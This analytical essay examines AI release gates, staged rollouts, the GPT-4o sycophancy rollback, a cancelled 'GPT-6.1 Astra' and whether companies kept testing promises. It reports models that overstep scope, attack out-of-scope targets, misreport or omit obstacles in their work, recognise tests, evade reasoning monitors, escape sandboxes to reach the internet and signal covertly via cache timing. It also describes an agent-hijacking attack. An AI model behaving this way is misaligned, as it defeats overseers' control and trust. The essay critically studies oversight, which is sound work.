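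In his Atlantic essay of 3 October 2026, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, David Robinson argued that relying on iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wrote that these failures become more dangerous as models become more capable, and that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express.

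Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes his standard as "something much closer to perfection the first time". Mint reports that he called for companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. It also reports his view that, before they build much more capable systems, companies need new science to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

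OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It added that it was working with more external evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI had just shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives some support to its claim that it holds models back. But it didn't address Robinson's main point, that a company can only learn from failures if it has them.

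The exposure arithmetic supports Robinson on that point, since a failure too rare to show up in testing will eventually happen in use if enough people have the model. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and whether anyone can reverse it. A developer can reasonably let some spam through to learn about it, but not attacks on hospitals. OpenAI partly conceded this in July, when it wrote that failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

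Robinson's argument has weaknesses too. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. AI companies can borrow the resulting methods, but nobody yet knows how well they work for AI. Some of Robinson's examples, including the attack on Hugging Face, happened while OpenAI was testing its models. They are evidence of poor internal security, and a slower release to customers would not have prevented them.

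### Problems with staging

A staged release gives some people a powerful tool before others. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, quotes OpenAI's complaint that the government's process for GPT-5.6 "keeps the best tools" from users and businesses. The complaint is fair, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in making it. A company with early access gets a head start on its competitors, and an organisation without it may have to defend itself with weaker tools. Solaiman also warns that restricted access leaves critical decisions with the large companies that build the models, which adds to their power.

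For some dangers, the purpose of a staged release is to give some people access before others. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain that software should have it first, so they can fix those flaws. This reason applies only to partners who can fix something, not to a large customer that just wants the newest model.

The developer may also choose partners for the wrong reasons, such as favouring its biggest customers or evaluators who are unlikely to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral third party, a "staged release board", decide who gets early access. This could bring in a wider range of users and reassure auditors that they won't lose access if they publish something unflattering. The customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6 took some of the choice away from OpenAI, but a government may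 not be neutral either. For example, it may prefer its own suppliers.

Leaks can end a stage early. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before releasing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers reduces this risk, but its partners can still share passwords or screens with people who weren't approved. For a dangerous model, the developer should treat the number of approved users as a minimum estimate of how many people have access.

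A hosted preview also gives limited assurance that releasing a model's weights is safe. Preview users get the model with its safeguards on, but people who download the weights can remove the safeguards or train the model further for a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recommends that, before sharing a model's weights, developers consider how a malicious user could modify it. Assessing such changes requires separate tests, which have to come before the release because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

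Lastly, a stage can be too short to affect the decision that follows it. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI left about three months between versions of GPT-2 but only 13 days between the preview and general release of GPT-5.6. Before the preview began, Altman told staff that he hoped to release the model to the public a "couple of weeks later". An expected end date that managers set before anyone has used the model is the same warning sign as a launch date set before testing, though Altman may have been willing to change the date if something went wrong.

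A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum number of sessions for the stage as well as a number of days. For 20 partners to produce 140,000 sessions in 13 days, each would need to average about 540 a day. A partner that builds the model into a busy product could easily do that, but one whose engineers try it by hand probably could not.

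## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw a release

At the end of a stage, a developer can widen the release, hold it at its present size, or withdraw the new version and restore the old one (a rollback). Safety frameworks set only a general condition for stopping, which is that the developer's safeguards cannot manage the risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a launch manager who sees complaints rising needs to know what threshold requires stopping the release and who can order it.

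### What a working gate contains

A company should write down its conditions for going ahead before anyone sees the results, because afterwards people who want to launch can usually find a reason why a bad result doesn't count. If a condition turns out to be badly chosen, the company can still change it, but someone has to record the change and the reason.

One named person should be able to refuse, with a named deputy for when that person is away. That person should not be responsible for sales or the launch date. If a more senior executive can overrule the refusal, they should have to do so in writing.

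Each stage needs a minimum number of days as well as sessions, because even a first day with plenty of sessions won't show what happens to someone who relies on the model's advice for two weeks.

The most useful measures compare the new version with the one it replaces, because the number of failures a company finds depends on how hard it looks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared how often its monitoring flagged misbehaviour by the new model and an earlier one across 54,000 internal tasks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Even with a sample that large, a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared could still occur once in every 18,000 tasks, by the 3/*n* rule. A company also needs some fixed limits, because if each version may be slightly worse than the last, every release can pass the comparison while the model becomes much worse over time.

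Staff should practise rolling back to the old version before they need to, and time how long the switch takes. The old version has to stay available, with enough computing capacity to serve all users. Holding the release at its current size is enough when staff are unsure whether to give the model to more people. But if they suspect that it is harming people who already have it, they should usually roll back first and investigate afterwards, since they can release the new version again later.

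This example of a release gate uses invented numbers. A company has given a new model to 1% of its customers, who produce a million sessions a day, and wants to extend it to 10%.

| Part of the gate | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions agreed | 1 June, before testing of the final checkpoint starts |
| Who can refuse | The head of safety testing, or a named deputy |
| Who can overrule | The chief executive, in writing, with a copy to the board |
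| Minimum stage | 14 days and 10 million sessions |
| Measures | Confirmed unauthorised actions, false reports of finished work, complaints, doubts from expert testers |
| Widen if | Both minimums are met, the new version is no worse than the old one on scope and honesty, and no tester's doubt is unexplained |
| Hold if | More than 35 confirmed unauthorised actions occur in a day (the old version averages 20) |
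| Withdraw if | One action causes serious damage, or staff cannot explain a hold within 24 hours |
| Rollback | Rehearsed in the week before the stage, with a target of one hour |

The limit of 35 is a compromise between false alarms and slow ones. Suppose the cases are independent and average λ a day. The chance of more than *k* cases in a day is then

1 − Σ e^(−λ)λⁱ/*i*!, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

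The next table compares three possible limits. A false alarm occurs when the new model is no worse than the old one (λ = 20) but exceeds the limit on at least one of the 14 days. The other columns give the chance of catching a model that is twice as bad (λ = 40).

| Hold if a day brings | False alarm in 14 days | Doubling caught on day 1 | Doubling caught by day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 cases | 81% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
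| More than 30 cases | 17% | 94% | Over 99% |
| More than 35 cases | 1% | 76% | 94% |

With a limit of 25, an ordinary model would probably set off the alarm during the stage, and staff would learn to ignore it. Raising the limit to 35 nearly eliminates false alarms, and a real doubling would still very likely trigger the alarm within two days. In practice, cases come in clusters, because one customer's faulty set-up can cause dozens in an hour. Counting affected customers instead of cases partly solves this.

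### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a great deal of favourable data when it made its best-known mistake in a release decision, which it describes frankly in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company was updating GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, as it had done five times in under a year. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal (a score that steers the model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

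The automated tests, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the update with those of users on the old version. The small group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. Its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

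OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease, and it went ahead with the release. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

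Late on Sunday night, OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults as it moved so many users back.

A longer A/B test would probably not have caught the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just used the same kind of rating to train the model. A model trained to win approval will score well on that measure however long the test runs.

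A sycophancy test with a pass mark could have caught the model's sycophancy before release. OpenAI had good reason to require one, since its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. A simple rule would be to have at least one release test for every behaviour the Model Spec rules out.

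The condition about unexplained doubts in the example above might have worked even without such a test, by holding the update until someone found out why the model felt off. It is the more valuable safeguard because it can catch problems nobody has listed, but it could also delay updates that are fine. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they have doubts about every update, the company would need a way to tell serious ones from matters of taste.

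A slower rollout would also have helped. Staff recognised the problem within a weekend once they were looking at real conversations and complaints. If only 10% of users had had the update that weekend, staff would probably still have noticed the problem, with a tenth as many people exposed.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, publish known limitations even for small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers are useful only if someone asks them the right questions, because they may enjoy flattery as much as anyone else.

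OpenAI's most important change was to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user data look good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) mainly to track progress. In September 2026, poor results on deception helped stop a launch.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

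In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These faults make each other worse, because a user who gets an inaccurate report may not discover that the agent exceeded its instructions in time to repair the damage.

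According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. But the model had improved at persisting when a task became difficult. OpenAI presented this as a trade-off, since a more persistent agent may also push past limits that should have stopped it.

By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It also lost a chance to promote the model the next day at DevDay, its annual developer conference.

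OpenAI did not give developers at DevDay the best model it had built, but it still had new products for them. It upgraded its cheaper model, the week-old GPT-6 Sol, to version 6.1, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Developers also got "dots", a new kind of always-on agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on dots to that model's system card the same day, 29 September.

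OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra did not stop its other launches, including the upgrade to GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol may not have had the same faults as Astra, despite the shared version number. A smaller model can behave quite differently, and OpenAI may have tested Sol and found it good enough.

GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale, was not a very reassuring baseline either. When UK AISI tested it in simulations, it sometimes kept attacking targets after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. In some cases it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Customers would probably see less of this behaviour with OpenAI's safeguards on, and the model may have detected that the targets were simulated. Still, cancelling the new version kept users on a model with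 a milder form of the same problem.

### Reading one cancellation

The decision is evidence against the claim that OpenAI always launches on schedule. The company had a finished model, a planned release month and a conference at which to present it, but it held the model back over behaviour that it had not treated as a reason to stop a launch in early 2025. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He added that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need a way to find out how the company made them.

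This decision was easier because OpenAI could keep selling the previous Astra, its agents had been involved in a series of security incidents that summer, and its chief executive had just backed calls to slow development. A similar decision would be harder if the company had no substitute on sale, the test results were borderline and a rival was already ahead.

Many releases followed over the next months. In October, OpenAI put GPT-6 into ordinary chat for all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to Geekweek's Polish report *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, gives safety results for an update to those two models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, gives safety results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

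GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Customers got a new Astra between 17 and 47 days later than OpenAI had planned in October, a short but real delay in a competitive market. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg story in Mint, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Since OpenAI had been working on the Astra line for months, the timing alone does not show that it rushed.

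According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI improved the model or lowered its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra may, for example, have been much better than the cancelled model and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra.

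GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. thezvi argues that if models increasingly recognise tests, similar scores mean their behaviour is getting worse. This seems right, though the results do not show how often the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause of the problem.

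OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these weaknesses, and it kept some restrictions. It planned to offer a version with fewer refusals on cybersecurity only to a small, separately approved group. The version for ordinary chat, dated 23 November, went to paying subscribers first, and Geekweek reports no date for free users. Starting with subscribers could be a cautious stage of the release or simply a way to sell subscriptions.

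The list of launches also doesn't show which models companies kept back. The staff who spoke to Axios said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had more powerful unreleased models. A company that decides against a release before announcing it usually leaves no public record of the decision, so the known cases probably understate how often companies hold models back. They also exclude cases where a company released a model despite similar doubts and nobody spoke up.

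### The first gate comes before internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face. No customer had access to the models yet, so a check at public release could not have prevented the harm.

OpenAI ran the models without the usual safeguards that a customer's version would have had, because it was relying on the sandbox to contain them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. In September, OpenAI wrote that, based on later tests, its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the incident. Testers often have good reason to switch safeguards off, but doing so means the most dangerous version of a model may be the one inside the company.

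Anthropic had a good point when it replied to the Axios report that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted by IBTimes UK. Employees may give a model access to source code, passwords and computing power that no customer would offer it. The first gate should therefore come before staff start using a model for their own work, and a test in which the model has tools and a possible route to the internet should count as use. Before such a test, someone should check the sandbox, limit what the model can reach, and name a person who can shut it down.

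OpenAI's rules for internal use were weaker than its rules for public release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written before the Hugging Face incident, applied a risk process to models released outside the company. The process covered internal models only "in some cases", and then for the risk that a model would get around oversight. In November, OpenAI closed part of this gap by requiring a safety review before internal deployment. That review alone would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during testing.

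OpenAI paused training twice in the months after the incident. In August it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, a research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) exploited a configuration error, got limited access to the internet and connected to an outside chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, along with any internal use that involved tools.

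The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had found in a wider review since July.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI closed many connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for logging, performance measurement and identity checks. It then tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. According to 凤凰网, the agents found flaws in almost all of the services still connected, which gave them a limited route to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments,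 with no network connection or shared files, exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache.

OpenAI pointed out that the agents had found no easy way out that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. A visible escape gives staff a chance to intervene. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without internet access for now, and gave them stored copies of web pages to practise on.

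A pause is a more effective check on a release if the company decides beforehand what conditions must be met to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, which leaves the standard to its own judgement. It still found and repaired real faults during the pause.

In September, OpenAI also proposed that safety cases should come before large training runs. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to development, including training, and argues that developers should be able to explain at that stage too why they think a system is safe enough.

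A safety case for a training run might rest on the claims that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it does, and that staff can stop it before it does damage. On 20 September the first claim proved false. The monitors worked well, raising an alert after 15 minutes. The third claim is doubtful, because a fast agent can do a great deal in two and a half hours, and this one seems to have done little harm partly because its access was limited. A reviewer who had asked for a timed shutdown drill before the run might have found the delay.

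Developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they train it. The evidence has to come from earlier models, such as the agents that OpenAI used to attack its own sandbox, and the new model may be better at escaping. The developer should therefore repeat the escape tests with checkpoints of the new model during training, and stop the run if one escapes.

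## Checking whether promises about testing were kept

Release gates and safety cases help only if a company sticks to them when a launch is at stake. Since 2023, AI companies have publicly promised to give government testers early access, publish safety reports, test on a schedule and let outsiders work inside their offices. Outsiders can check many of these promises from public documents. Often the main difficulty is that a promise is too vague for anyone to show it was broken, or that it has changed since the company made it.

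### Reaching a verdict

Checking a promise starts with its exact wording at the time the company made it. Companies often revise their safety frameworks, so the current web page may no longer contain the promise. The checker should then write down when the promise was due and what would count as keeping it, before looking at what the company did. Otherwise critics and supporters can adjust the standard to fit the conclusion they want.

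The best evidence is a dated document from someone outside the company, such as an evaluator's report. A system card is good evidence of what the developer published and when, but weaker evidence of what its testers were able to do. The company's own explanation is also worth finding, because it sometimes changes the conclusion.

A company has kept a promise if it did what it said by the due date, and kept it late if it did so afterwards. If it changed the promise before that date, the verdict is "changed before it fell due". This is less serious than breaking it, provided people could see the change and stop relying on the old version. A company has broken a promise if it neither changed it in time nor carried it out. Some promises can't be checked because the wording is too loose or the evidence is secret. If a company set no date and has done only part of what it promised, the case stays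 open.

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, grouped models by AI Safety Level (ASL), with stricter protections at each level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a promise in the policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". To keep that promise, Anthropic had to publish both the abilities that would put a model at ASL-4 and tests that would give early warning of them.

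When Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, its policy described the ASL-4 abilities in general terms but did not include the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had turned the levels into sets of safeguards that did not need to be defined in advance.

The verdict is therefore "changed before it fell due", with two reservations. Anthropic's main list of policy changes did not mention that this promise had been removed, so readers had to find the change in a marked-up PDF. The original promise also applied before training an ASL-3 model, so the verdict would be harsher if Anthropic had begun training Opus 4 before October 2024.

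### Thirteen promises

The table covers other promises about testing, checked with the same method. Many were included because somebody complained about them, so the table does not show how often companies keep such promises in general.

| Promise | When it fell due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers: early access for UK government testers (2023) | No date | Patchy at first, regular for some developers later | Impossible to check as worded |
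| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon: publish a safety framework (2024) | February 2025 | All three published in time | Kept |
| xAI: publish a safety framework (2024) | February 2025 | Draft on time, full version in August 2025 | Kept late |
| OpenAI: report on significant new models (2023), for GPT-4o | Release, May 2024 | System card 87 days later | Kept late |
| Google: report on significant new models (2023), for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Release, March 2025 | Model card 22 days later | Kept late |
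| OpenAI: report on significant new models (2023), for GPT-4.1 | Release, April 2025 | No system card | Impossible to check, since the scope is unclear |
| OpenAI: test versions of its models trained for misuse | Before release | No result for a model newer than GPT-4o in the o3-mini report | Apparently broken |
| Anthropic: test for dangerous abilities every three months (2023) | Every three months | One set of tests three days late | Kept late |
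| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 (2023) | May 2025 at the latest | Policy revised in October 2024 | Changed before it fell due |
| OpenAI: hold back high-risk models until safeguards reduce the risk (2023) | First high-risk model | Exception added in April 2025 | Changed before it fell due |
| Anthropic: pause if its safeguards are inadequate (2023) | When safeguards fall short | Pledge dropped in February 2026 | Changed before it fell due, as far as outsiders can tell |
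| Anthropic: embedded evaluators with employee-level access (2026) | No date | METR team in place by October | Kept so far |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators with employee-like access (2026) | No date | Narrower access agreed in November | Open, and short of the promise |

Of the promises in the table, only OpenAI's promise to run the tests on specially trained models described earlier looks broken. OpenAI's defence is that no standard requires such tests. That may be true, but the company had promised to run them.

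### What a scorecard can measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company scored a point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

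The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, equivalent to four. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%.

Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them mostly use other companies' models, so the commitment barely applied to them. Others may have had good security reasons for not describing their defences.

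Three of the researchers' 30 indicators are about testing: one for internal red-teaming, one for external red-teaming and one for the range of risks covered. Seven more are about public reporting, including whether a company reports its safety evaluations and the adversarial tests it used to decide that a model was fit to release. None of the 30 covers how long testers had or when a report came out.

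The scores are of little use for judging launch pressure, because a company can meet the indicator for external red-teaming whether it gives outside testers a few days or months. OpenAI ranked first over a period in which it squeezed GPT-4o's main risk tests into a week and published the system card almost three months after launch.

The scores also measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, which is fair to the companies because each controls its own score. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, so a low score may mean that a company did the work without describing it. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and suggest that companies report on progress after six months. Both changes would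 make a study like theirs more informative.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers publish at release with what appears afterwards. They collected 186 reports that developers published with a new model and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders and 17 entirely from developers. In the remaining 20, developers reported results for rivals' models as well as their own. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and outsiders covered subjects such as bias more broadly and rigorously.

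Test results published only after a launch cannot help customers who had to decide on the first day whether to adopt the model. The results probably did not affect the release decision either, although a company may have run the tests before the launch and published the results later.

The study by Reuel and colleagues covers effects on society, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It excludes developers' joint work with METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI because that work deals with other risks, such as biosecurity. The findings therefore do not show whether companies reported their dangerous-capability tests on time. The researchers' interviews with developers are more widely relevant, and revealed that companies give low priority to disclosures about matters such as costs and working conditions unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

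### Early access for government testers

In June 2023, UK prime minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for research and safety. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments and leading companies backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The plan did not specify which models companies had to share, how long before launch, or how much access they had to give.

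Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. His explanation is believable, since the UK institute was new and nobody had worked out how to share an unreleased model safely. But the companies could have raised the difficulty before they let the prime minister announce their agreement.

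Practice later improved, and UK AISI tested several Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before release, although it had very little time with some of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI said it had worked with both the US and UK institutes, and that "third party assessors" had received early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. This is OpenAI's own account, and it is unclear whether "third party assessors" includes the two institutes or only the private groups that OpenAI also named.

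Even when a company gives testers early access, they may find the worst problems after launch. OpenAI gave CAISI, the US institute, early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's agent. It first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The attacker could remotely control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI had given CAISI the early access it agreed to, but this was not enough for CAISI to develop the attack before customers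 got the product.

### Late frameworks and late reports

The commitments companies signed at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul were easier to check because they included a deadline. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, in time for the summit, which suggests that a public deadline can work.

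xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a document on 10 February too, but labelled it a draft. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it placed no limits on the models the company was about to release. xAI gave itself three months to finish it. That deadline passed on 10 May without any public explanation, and the full framework appeared on 20 August, 102 days later.

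Whether xAI kept its Seoul promise depends on whether a draft counts as a framework. The table lists the promise as "kept late" because a draft that applies to no current model is hard to accept as one. A draft cannot satisfy xAI's second promise, which was to finish the framework within three months.

The White House commitments required companies to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations and limitations, but set no deadline. The natural reading is that the report should come with the release, when customers and researchers first need it. On that reading, OpenAI was 87 days late with the system card for GPT-4o, which it published on 8 August 2024. Outside red-teamers kept testing the model until late June, so part of the delay reflects testing that was unfinished at launch.

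Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April. It said the March release was experimental, meant to gather feedback from limited use, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It also said it had already tested the model for safety. But within days it opened the experimental version to free users, so the release was no longer limited in any useful sense. Calling a release experimental should not affect when the public learns about the model's risks.

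OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, and would not get one. The original wording of the White House commitments gives OpenAI's position some support. According to Wang and colleagues, the version OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

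GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at programming, but OpenAI already had stronger models for other work. Nobody had defined "overall", so an outsider cannot say with confidence that OpenAI was obliged to report on GPT-4.1. The July wording also means that a company whose models were always less capable than the leader's would never have to report on any of them, however dangerous they became.

Anthropic's delay was much shorter, and the company disclosed it. Its 2023 policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It said it had used the extra days to improve the tests and that the delay posed minimal risk. It also admitted that better prompting methods might have slightly improved the models' performance in some evaluations,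 which could matter more than the delay.

Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed testing. A longer interval can produce better tests, but it also gives a model more time to acquire a dangerous ability before the next test. The company deserves credit for reporting a breach that no outsider would have noticed. A rival may have missed its own deadlines by weeks without reporting it.

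### Promises rewritten before they applied

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if safeguards had reduced the risk to medium or below. In April 2025 the company added a provision that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

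Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

The argument for such conditions is serious. When a careful company holds back a model, customers may buy a careless rival's instead, leaving the careful company with less money for safety research. A promise that managers would abandon under pressure also misleads everyone who relies on it, so a weaker promise that they intend to keep may be worth more.

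How convincing this argument is depends on the danger. If a rival has already released a model that helps criminals break into computer networks, a second model with the same ability may add little. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a rival's recklessness is a poor reason to relax, because every new model adds a risk of its own. If two models each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, releasing both instead of one would raise the total chance from 5% to 9.75%.

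OpenAI's clause partly allows for this by requiring an assessment of the overall risk. But OpenAI would make that assessment itself, just after a competitor had launched something impressive. It would also have to judge the competitor's safeguards, probably with little inside knowledge.

The conditions in these promises can also trigger each other. If two companies each promise to be careful unless the other releases a risky model, one such release, or a mistaken belief that it has happened, frees them both. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to copy an opponent who had just made an unsafe choice, and OpenAI's clause comes close to making such copying company policy.

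Anthropic's condition is weakest in a close race, because no company then has a significant lead. The race model described earlier also predicts the least caution in a close race, so the company loses its reason to pause when the public most needs it to. A fairer condition would require someone outside the company to confirm that a rival had created the risk, and would expire after a fixed time unless the company publicly renewed it.

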